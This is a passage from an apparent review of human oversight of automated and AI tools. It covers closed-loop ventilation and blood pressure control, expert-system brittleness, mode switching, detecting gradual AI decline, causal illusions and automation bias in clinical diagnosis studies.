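A nurse who rarely looks at the automation may be slow to notice that it has changed state or reached a limit. *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* (Buehler, Herling and colleagues, 2021) reports where 28 intensive care nurses in Zurich looked while caring for patients on closed-loop ventilation. The ventilator measured oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in exhaled air, then adjusted the oxygen supply, the pressure that keeps the lungs open and the volume of air per minute.

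Each nurse wore eye-tracking glasses for about an hour of normal work. The researchers divided the ventilator's display into five areas. Three were familiar from ordinary ventilation: the settings, breathing curves and numerical readings. The other two showed how the closed loop was controlling oxygen and ventilation.

The nurses looked at the ventilator for a median of 13% of the time. They spent most of that time on the settings and numerical readings, and little on the two closed-loop panels. The 16 nurses with more than a year's experience of the system looked at the oxygen panel for longer than the 12 with less experience of it. They also looked at the ventilation panel for longer, but that difference was not statistically significant.

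Buehler and colleagues suggest that nurses had not fully adapted their habits to supervising automation and needed more training. But looking at the familiar readings may be sensible, because a panel that shows what the loop is meant to do can look normal while the patient's breathing gets worse. Airway pressure or exhaled carbon dioxide might show the problem sooner. The analysis also left out time spent looking at the patient, which could be the best check.

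The nurses also answered questionnaires about the system:

| Statement (rated 0–7) | Newer nurses, median | Experienced nurses, median |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid of making mistakes with it | 3 | 1 |
| Had enough knowledge to use it | 5 | 6 |
| Its use is safe | 3.5 | 3 |
| Intend to keep using it | 7 | 7 |

Both groups gave the highest possible rating for their intention to keep using the system, although they rated it only moderately safe. Closed-loop ventilation was the unit's default, so a nurse who left it on may have been following normal practice rather than expressing trust. The lower fear among experienced nurses could reflect skill or be an early sign of complacency.

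No emergencies occurred during the recordings, and the study did not test how nurses responded to a failing loop. It therefore shows what nurses watched during routine care but not who would have switched to manual ventilation.

### Overriding an automatic blood pressure controller

A clinician who suspects a fault in an automatic blood pressure control loop has to decide whether it lies in the sensor, the controller, the pump or the patient. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* describes a controller that its developers tested on a computer, on a bench and in two pigs. They expect clinicians to override it when a component plainly fails, such as by losing power, and in less clear cases, such as when the controller doesn't reach the target pressure.

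One of the pigs showed how hard the less clear cases can be. The controller gave norepinephrine but kept the pressure within 5 mmHg of its targets only 56.9% of the time on average, and the pressure never settled there. The pig was undergoing surgery, was cold and had probably lost a lot of blood, so it needed a transfusion more than norepinephrine. Switching to manual and giving more norepinephrine would not have corrected the treatment.

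The clinician also needs to know how the sensor's readings can be wrong. A catheter in an artery transmits pressure through a column of fluid to an electronic sensor. If the sensor sits 10 cm too high, it reads about 7 mmHg too low, and the controller gives too much norepinephrine. A badly damped signal can also distort the peaks of the pressure wave. In one study cited in the paper, 30.7% of heart and blood vessel surgery patients had an underdamped signal, which overstated peak pressure by 28.5 mmHg on average. The error is usually smaller for mean pressure, which this controller uses.

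Equipment faults of this kind seem rare in incident reports. Of 10,518 anaesthesia incidents in a voluntary database, 27 were attributed to arterial pressure equipment, six of them to a sensor at the wrong height. In one of the six, nobody recognised the patient's low pressure and several organs failed. But staff can report only the faults they notice, so such a database probably undercounts silent failures.

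The controller itself can make a brief fault last longer. It sets the dose with the formula

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d (d*e*/d*t*),

where *e* is the gap between the target and the measured pressure. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the total gap built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing.

Suppose the sensor reads 8 mmHg too low for one minute while the true pressure is on target. With the constants from the paper's computer model (*K*ₚ = 0.3 and *K*ᵢ = 0.014 per second), the first term adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 units to the dose. The second term adds 0.014 × 8 × 60 = 6.7 units by the end of the minute. The third is zero because the gap is steady. If the sensor then recovers, the 2.4 units disappear at once, but the 6.7 units remain until the measured pressure has been above the target for some time.

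A clinician who takes over at that moment therefore starts with a dose based mostly on a false reading. Switching to manual and keeping the pump at its current rate would preserve the error. To override the loop safely, the clinician needs an independent pressure reading, the current infusion rate, and some idea of the rate the patient needed before the false readings began.

The developers propose that when the system detects a fault, it could switch to a "safe mode" with a fixed infusion rate and loud alarms. In this mode, which is neither automatic nor manual control, the pump would still deliver the drug but no longer respond to the patient's pressure. A clinician who missed the change would keep waiting for the pump to correct the pressure.

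Manual control carries risks too. In a multicentre study cited by the same paper, 60% of infusions with programmable pumps involved an error, such as a wrong rate or a bypassed dose limit, though most of these errors did no harm.

### When an expert system goes off track

Expert systems, which apply rules drawn from specialists, usually give advice rather than control equipment, so an operator takes control by setting the advice aside and solving the problem directly. These systems can be brittle, performing well in situations their designers anticipated and badly in others.

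Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system directed the search, and the technicians mainly gathered the data it requested. This arrangement failed when a fault was new to the system, an instruction was vague or someone had made a mistake earlier. To recover, technicians had to know the equipment well and take an active part in diagnosis. Technicians who only supplied readings had little basis for noticing that the system was pursuing the wrong fault.

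When a storm or another problem blocks a planned route, pilots have to find a new one that balances safety, fuel, time and comfort. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots this task and a computer aid, to compare ways of dividing the work between pilot and computer. The aid came in three versions, which differed in how much help they gave and when.

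*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one of three versions of a flight-planning interface led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of plan. The size of this effect is uncertain because the study had only 30 pilots. If each version was tested by ten of them, a fourfold difference could mean as few as four pilots against one. The pilots also thought aloud as they worked, which gave the researchers evidence of how they reached their decisions as well as which plans they chose.

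*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, which reports on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots, attributes the effect to the timing of the advice. A computer recommendation that came early in a person's own evaluation influenced both how they saw the situation and how they compared the alternatives. This makes a poor recommendation hard to catch. A pilot who has already judged the weather can check the computer's route against that judgement, but one who sees the route first may pay most attention to whatever supports it.

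A computer can instead comment after the person has begun working. Blood bank technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack transfused cells. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a system that critiqued technologists' work as they identified antibodies. Across four cases, technologists with the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than a control group without it (*p* < 0.000005).

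This result supports critiquing as a form of help, but the control group had no computer advice, so the comparison can't show whether a critique is safer than a recommendation from the same system. The result also combines four cases, so it doesn't show how technologists respond when the critique is wrong.

Together, these studies suggest that people recover more easily from a tool's failure when they have done enough of the work to form their own view. In flight planning and blood testing, whether they did enough depended partly on the tool's design. The same pilot might have rejected a poor plan with a different version of the aid, so it would be a mistake to divide operators simply into vigilant and passive ones.

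### What distinct modes offer and what they cost

Named modes make it easier for people to share what they know about a tool. If a nurse tells a colleague that the loop is in manual, both know who is adjusting the dose. An operator can also check which mode the tool is in, as long as the display is clear and correct.

Distinct modes can also give operators a clear way out of automation. When air traffic control began to change its instructions quickly, the pilots Sarter and Woods studied tended to switch from the more complex automatic modes to more direct control. They called this "escaping" from the computer. Intensive care staff who distrust a ventilator have an even simpler way out, since they can disconnect the patient and ventilate by hand.

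The pilots often switched out of automatic mode because the computer was too much work to reprogram at that pace, rather than because they had concluded that the automation was failing. An operator may therefore take control at the right moment without an accurate idea of what the tool is doing wrong, so switching is weak evidence of a good mental model.

Each added mode gives operators another set of rules to learn and another state to track. Woods and colleagues found that pilots coped by becoming proficient in a few modes and neglecting the rest. Doctors with a new operating theatre monitor similarly kept its flexible display in one fixed arrangement. These habits make the tool easier to use in routine work but leave operators less prepared when an unusual event forces them into an unfamiliar mode.

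Designers can reduce the work by automating the switch between modes. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* points out that closed-loop anaesthesia systems still require doctors to change modes by hand as a patient goes to sleep and wakes up. The paper explores using surveillance video to predict when surgery will start. Automatic switching could remove a distraction at a busy time, but it would also introduce mode changes that the operator did not directly command, which pilots tend to miss.

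Switching to manual mode is useful only if the operator is ready to take over. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends that a system alert the clinician to take control when a patient does not respond as expected, much as an autopilot alerts a pilot. But an alert can't give the operator the skill to work manually. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people manage simulated air traffic with automation that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to resolve the conflicts it missed.

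In 2009, the automatic system on Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings and soon returned control to the pilots in a clear handover. The flight controls also switched to a mode without stall protection, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the official accident report, which lists "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" among the contributing causes.

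## Noticing that a tool has started to fail

The pilots of flight 447 knew that the automation had handed back control, but after a silent failure, the operator first has to discover the problem. Until the clinician in the blood pressure example looks at the monitor, their estimate of the odds that the cuff has failed stays at its starting value, however far the readings drift, and they have no reason to consider taking control.

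### Where operators look

Operators with several tasks check each one now and then. If a clinician checks a monitor every ten minutes, a failure that begins at a random moment goes unseen for five minutes on average. A slow drift takes longer to notice, because the first check after it begins may show a pressure of 63 instead of 65, a change too small to suggest a failure.

How often operators check a tool depends partly on how likely they think it is to fail, and a long run without errors makes failure seem unlikely. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours, and that operators of systems that fail once every 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Someone who supervises such a system for 1,000 hours a year over a 40-year career has about a 0.4% chance of seeing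 it fail, so almost nobody learns from experience that it can fail.

Operators can miss a tool's failures even when they divide their attention sensibly. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, discuss software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Readers learn, correctly, that an unmarked image seldom contains cancer, so they may search it less thoroughly. If 10 of every 1,000 images show cancer, and the software marks nine of those 10 along with 400 of the 990 healthy ones, only one of the 591 unmarked images shows cancer. Skimming the unmarked images is nearly always harmless, but a reader who does so will probably miss the one cancer that the software missed.

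Alberdi and colleagues describe other ways readers can make the same mistake. False marks take time to examine, which leaves less time for searching the rest of the image. A reader may also start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman whose image has no mark. In their study of mammogram readers, the software led to some extra errors even among readers who said they distrusted it. So complacency can't explain all such errors, and telling readers to trust the software less might not prevent them.

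### Looking without taking it in

Inattentional blindness is the failure to perceive something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. A clinician checking how much drug remains in the pump may not notice that a pressure curve has lost its normal shape. Eye-tracking, as in the study of Zurich nurses, can show that someone looked at a display, but not that they perceived what was on it.

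Operators can also notice evidence that a tool is failing but attribute it to something else. The heart surgery doctors, for instance, treated their patients' changing condition without suspecting the pump. An operator may even recognise several of a tool's mistakes and override them one by one without concluding that the tool has got worse, and so have no reason to check the next case more carefully.

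### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI's performance declines. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. Schlicker and colleagues call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident physicians, who practise under supervision, and 11 more experienced doctors.

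The participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it became less accurate in each block of ten recordings. Half the recordings in every block were normal.

| Block | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
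| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

Each recording came with two animations of the sound. In the fourth block, the researchers took the animations from a different recording, so they no longer matched what the participant heard. This mismatch was meant as a further sign of a serious malfunction.

Half the participants saw the AI's advice before hearing each recording. The other half listened first, gave their own classification, and could revise it after seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected listening first to help, because it forces people to think about the case before the AI can influence them. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated their confidence in every classification and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the system.

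Participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would give 50%. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI, so they rejected some of its wrong advice, but they did worse than participants did before seeing any advice.

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice did not help overall. In the last block, the final answers of participants who did so were right only 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Yet the answer-first group's initial answers were about as accurate in that block as at the start, so some of them must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Alberdi and colleagues warned in 2009 that requiring a provisional decision might not prevent errors if it added to time pressure, but participants here could replay each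 sound as often as they liked.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline. Ten of these had seen the advice first and eight had answered first, so there is no sign that answering first made the decline easier to notice.

Both figures come from people's memories. Some participants may have noticed the decline and not thought to mention it, while the direct question may have prompted others to say they had noticed something. Every participant worked with the failing AI, so the study can't show how many people would have reported a decline in an AI that stayed accurate.

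### Why confidence fell along with trust

Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03, and confidence in the final classification fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice also became less confident in those initial answers, even though the answers were no less accurate. That confidence was clearly lower by the third block, whereas trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth.

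Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. A calculation shows why this could happen even to someone who reasons well. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time without help and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is the AI are

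(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 0.192 / 0.032 = 6.

The physician should therefore side with the AI, and each disagreement looks to them like more evidence of their own poor hearing. If they had known that the AI was right only half the time, the odds would have been 4 to 1 in their favour.

A physician who isn't told the correct diagnoses can still notice how often they disagree with the AI. An 80% accurate physician would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 2 recordings in 10. Over the four blocks of the experiment, the expected number of disagreements per 10 recordings rises from 2.6 to 4.4, then to 5 and 8. But a physician who was guessing would also disagree with a working AI on about half the recordings. Only the last block clearly suggests that the AI is at fault, because a guessing physician would disagree with it on eight or more recordings out of ten only about 5% of the time.

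A participant could therefore have a growing sense that something was wrong without knowing what, which would lower both trust and confidence. Tiredness may also have lowered the ratings, because the blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures could have unsettled participants in the last block. A doctor in a clinic could also examine the patient and might have more reason to question the AI, but would have less time to do so.

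### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Participants in the heart-sound experiment had little besides their own hearing to check the AI against. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians more direct evidence by showing them what happened to each patient. The AI in these two experiments was wrong from the start, so the physicians had to notice a constant fault instead of a decline.

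In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give the drug to each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

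The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, for whom the AI expected little benefit. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. On average, they were about right for the second group, at 51, but overrated the drug for the highly sensitive group, at 69.5.

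The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that did nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The belief that one event causes another when it does not is called a causal illusion. To avoid it, a physician has to compare recoveries with the drug against recoveries without it. *When Success Is Not Enough*, another study of how people judge treatments, gives the rule as

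Δ*p* = *P*(outcome | cause) − *P*(outcome | no cause).

For the useless drug, the difference in recovery rates with and without treatment is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. A physician who thinks only of treated patients sees most of them recover and may credit the drug. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* reports that people who are free to choose usually treat more than half of cases, which encourages the illusion that the drug works, and that treating fewer reduces it.

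The physicians' own choices also affected what they could learn. The average dosing rates and the programmed recovery rates imply that a typical physician saw roughly the following:

| Drug and AI label | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
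| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

With the effective drug, a physician who followed the AI's labels would have seen about five more recoveries in the highly sensitive group. The group did better only because more of its members got the drug, though the result seems to confirm the AI's classification. The physician would also have seen just three untreated patients from that group, too few to show how the group would have fared without the drug.

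With the useless drug, 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered, so the total gave the labels no such support. However, each physician saw twice as many treated patients recover in the highly sensitive group (16 against 8). The average ratings for this group, 69.5 in one experiment and 67.6 in the other, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. That is what one would expect if many physicians ignored the untreated patients, though the lower ratings for the other group don't fit this explanation as well.

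Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been reasonable for the physicians to defer to the labels. The disease was unfamiliar, they had no other information about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Medical training also teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is stronger for the dosing decisions than for the ratings, and for the first experiment than for the second. A label about which patients respond more gives no reason to believe that a drug works when untreated patients recover just as often.

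Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or who viewed AI more favourably, to be more affected by the labels. In the first experiment, neither perceived reliability nor attitude towards AI had a significant effect on how often physicians gave the drug.

The physicians made much the same mistakes as lay people had in two earlier experiments with 99 internet users and 170 psychology students (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*). The earlier experiments used the same recovery rates as the later ones, but nobody mentioned AI, the labels were worded slightly differently, and participants had either a tight or a generous budget for buying the drug.

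Medical training evidently did not protect the physicians from the error. But the comparison can't show that they were as prone to it as lay people, because the two groups did different versions of the task. In the experiment with the effective drug, lay people with a generous budget treated both kinds of patients at similar rates, whereas the physicians, who had no budget limit, did not. The labels may have influenced the physicians more, or the mention of AI may have made the labels more persuasive. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give both groups the same task, with and without the mention of AI.

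The lay experiments give better evidence that people's own choices can mislead them, because the researchers assigned the budgets at random. Participants with a tight budget gave less of the drug to patients with the less favourable label and then rated it as less effective for them. The number of doses given accounted for the budget's effect on the ratings. Yet even the internet users with a generous budget, who treated both groups about equally, rated the effective drug lower for the patients labelled barely sensitive. The label therefore seems to have influenced participants' ratings directly as well as through the evidence they collected.

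### Silent and announced failures in a car

An announcement makes a failure much easier to notice, but it doesn't necessarily make people take control. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) studied this in a driving simulator. Thirty-seven people completed three 12-minute trips in a car that could drive itself on the motorway. While the car drove itself, they did a word search on paper. They could take over at any time, but the car never prompted them to.

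On one trip, the car overtook another vehicle without showing its turn signals on the displays, and nothing drew attention to the failure. On another, the touchscreen showed a notice that the driver's personal data had been locked and a demand for £200 in Bitcoin. The third trip had no failure. The automated driving worked properly on all three.

| | Silent failure | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|
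| Drivers with usable recordings | 32 | 33 |
| Took over within a minute | 6 | 9 |
| Average time driving manually, among those who took over | 19 seconds | 32 seconds |

Nobody took over on the trip without a failure. The difference between six and nine drivers was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in driving time. With so few takeovers, a real difference is still possible. The announced failure did affect whether drivers returned to the puzzle, with 24 doing so after the ransom demand and 32 after the silent failure. Some drivers may have responded by watching the car more closely instead of taking the wheel.

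Of the six drivers who took over after the silent failure, only one said they had noticed the missing signals. The other five may have disliked the overtaking manoeuvre or wanted to know what the car was doing. Counting all six takeovers as successful detection would therefore overstate how many drivers noticed the failure.

It is also unclear whether drivers should have taken over, because the car was still driving well and those who took over steered less steadily than the automation. One driver crashed four seconds after the ransom demand appeared. Payre and colleagues conclude that drivers may leave the automation on when a connected feature fails but will take over when the driving itself goes wrong. The experiment can't support the second claim, because the automated driving never failed.

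An alert can also leave the operator unsure what has failed. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of people supervising automation, notes that operators who have become passive supervisors may struggle to find the source of a problem and choose the right response. For example, a driver who sees a ransom demand on the car's screen knows that someone has tampered with the screen, but not whether the steering is safe.

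### Sudden, gradual and case-specific failures

A sudden failure should be the easiest to notice, because the operator can compare the tool's current work with its work a few minutes earlier. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) analyses data from a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped abruptly. Players' performance with the advice fell from 0.696 to 0.208, then recovered to 0.328, less than half the original level. Their unaided play did not change, so the loss came from the advice rather than a decline in their chess.

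The partial recovery suggests that players adapted within the ten trials after the change. But they could have improved by rejecting one bad move at a time, without knowing that the AI had got worse. To find out whether they knew, researchers would have to ask, as Schlicker and colleagues did.

Liu measures the harm from such a failure by its duration as well as its depth. If *p*(*t*) is performance at time *t* as a fraction of its level before the failure, the average loss over a period of length *T* is

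*L* = (1/*T*) ∫ max(0, 1 − *p*(*t*)) d*t*.

Suppose a sudden failure cuts performance by 70% for two hours out of ten, until the operator notices and fully restores it. The average loss over the ten hours is 14%. If performance instead slips by five percentage points each hour, from a 5% loss in the first hour to 50% in the tenth, the average loss is 27.5%. Because the operator doesn't intervene, the slow decline does more damage even though its largest hourly loss is smaller.

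In medicine, a tool's decline can be far slower than in these examples. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* that a gradual decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. They describe a study of 1.83 million Maryland hospital discharge records in which models predicting hospital deaths could remain effective for more than a year after training, but gradually got worse.

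One clinician usually sees too few cases to notice a gradual rise in a tool's error rate. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 15%, and a clinician learns the true outcome of 100 cases a month. The clinician would expect 15 errors a month instead of 10, but even an unchanged tool would make 15 or more errors in about 7% of months. A hospital that follows 2,000 cases would expect 300 errors instead of 200, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. To notice a gradual failure, someone has to compare pooled outcomes with a fixed baseline from when the tool worked well. With a blood pressure cuff, one clinician can detect drift by occasionally taking a reading with a separate arm cuff.

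Pooled outcomes can still hide a failure that affects only certain cases. If a tool's error rate jumps from 10% to 60% for one patient in twenty and stays at 10% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 12.5%. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a tool that helps the average patient may increase the risk for patients of a particular age or ethnic group. Finding such a failure requires outcomes for each type of case, including those the tool did not flag. For mammogram software, this means following up women with unmarked images to see who is later found to have cancer. For the drug in the Vinas experiments, it means comparing treated and untreated patients under each label.

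Experience with one kind of failure may not prepare an operator for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it miss faults during training checked the alarm function more carefully and made fewer omission errors than those who had only heard that it might fail. But they didn't check its diagnoses more carefully, and they were no less likely to act on a wrong one.

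## What clinicians do when a single recommendation is wrong

An operator who knows that a tool can fail still has to judge each piece of advice. Most medical experiments on over-reliance study this judgement by giving a clinician one wrong recommendation about one patient and recording whether the clinician follows it.

### How the experiments work

Researchers give clinicians cases with known answers and mix wrong advice in with correct advice. They then compare the clinicians' decisions after wrong advice with their decisions after correct advice, their decisions without advice, or both.

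Comparing wrong advice with right advice, instead of with no advice, can double the apparent harm. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 90% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 40 percentage points, but only 20 of those points are harm caused by wrong advice. The other 20 are the benefit that right advice would have provided. Researchers need an unaided condition to separate the two.

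In a stricter version, each clinician judges the same case twice, first alone and then with advice. The researchers count negative consultations, in which a clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. This excludes clinicians who were already wrong before seeing the advice. To judge whether the tool helps overall, researchers also need to count the wrong answers that clinicians corrected after good advice.

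These studies don't test whether an operator will leave a failing automatic mode. The clinician is already making the decision, so there is no automatic process to stop or task to take back. Clinicians can also reject one answer and still use the tool on the next case. The planted errors have no common starting point, so researchers can't measure how long a clinician keeps relying on the tool after it begins to fail.

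### Prescribing with misleading alerts

Hospital prescribing software often warns doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribe for nine invented patients. One prescription on each patient's list was unsafe for that patient. Depending on the scenario, the software correctly warned about the unsafe prescription, gave no alerts, or missed it and warned about a safe drug instead.

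| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe prescription | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The first row counts omission errors and the second counts commission errors. The 78% overstates the software's influence, because students missed about half of the unsafe prescriptions even without alerts. The wrong alerts account for the other 29 percentage points, but they account for nearly all of the safe drugs that students left out.

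The students could have caught these errors. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert. Interrupting students with a dose calculation made no clear difference to their errors, and neither did giving them 17 pieces of information about a patient instead of six. So overload doesn't seem to explain why they failed to check.

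These figures also suggest roughly how often such software could be wrong before it did more harm than good. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, students made 56 mistakes per 100 scenarios without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. If the alerts were wrong in a third of scenarios, students would make about as many mistakes as without them. But people may check less when wrong alerts are rare, and failing to catch an overdose can be much worse than leaving out a drug.

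In an earlier review, *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) searched 13,821 papers and included the 74 that met their criteria. Most research showed that decision support improved overall performance, but often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. The review linked over-reliance to users' trust, confidence and experience of the task, and to workload and time limits.

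### Radiologists at three levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine a patient's next step in care. A supposed AI suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave readers reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

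| Experience | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. Dratsch was surprised that even highly experienced readers were affected, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

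Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

Sánchez also describes a smaller study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, however, so the study doesn't show how often readers miss cancers this way in practice.

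### Physicians who had trained with AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician in the trial had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could see unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

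Consulting the chatbot was optional, and the physicians could also use conventional resources. About 70% of each group chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave the most points for the leading diagnosis, and further points for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) overall and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

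These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The loss would be larger among physicians who consulted the chatbot, because those who didn't consult it never read the errors and were unlikely to be misled by them.

The trial can't show whether the AI course helped because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had taken it. Some physicians still followed wrong advice, but they might have followed more of it without the course. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard.

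Qazi's trial also can't show that the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice, because it lacks a baseline score without the chatbot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial that 58 physicians completed, the average score was 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. If the physicians in Qazi's trial would also have scored about 43% without the chatbot, even the group with flawed advice did far better with it overall. That group also did better on the flawed cases alone, where it averaged roughly 60% by the estimate above. But the two trials may have differed in their cases and participants, so the score from one can't serve as the baseline for the other.

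Wrong advice can make people perform worse than they would without it, as it did for the medical students and the breast-screening readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that found the same. Whether the physicians in Qazi's trial also did worse depends on how well they would have diagnosed the cases on their own.

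### Does it matter that the advice came from a machine?

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that any wrong information lowers diagnostic accuracy. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken opinion may also make a worse diagnosis. If so, a lower score after wrong advice from a chatbot doesn't show that physicians defer to machines in particular. The trial can't rule this out because all the advice in it came from ChatGPT.

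To settle the question, researchers would have to give another randomly chosen group the same wrong suggestions, identically worded, but attribute them to a human specialist. If physicians followed the chatbot more often than the specialist, that would be evidence of special deference to AI, but if they followed both equally, the trial would have measured a general weakness for wrong advice. The researchers would also need a group without suggestions, to find out whether the wrong ones did more harm than leaving physicians to work alone.

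Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared AI and human advice on chest X-rays. In their study, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight cases, receiving accurate advice for six and inaccurate advice for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

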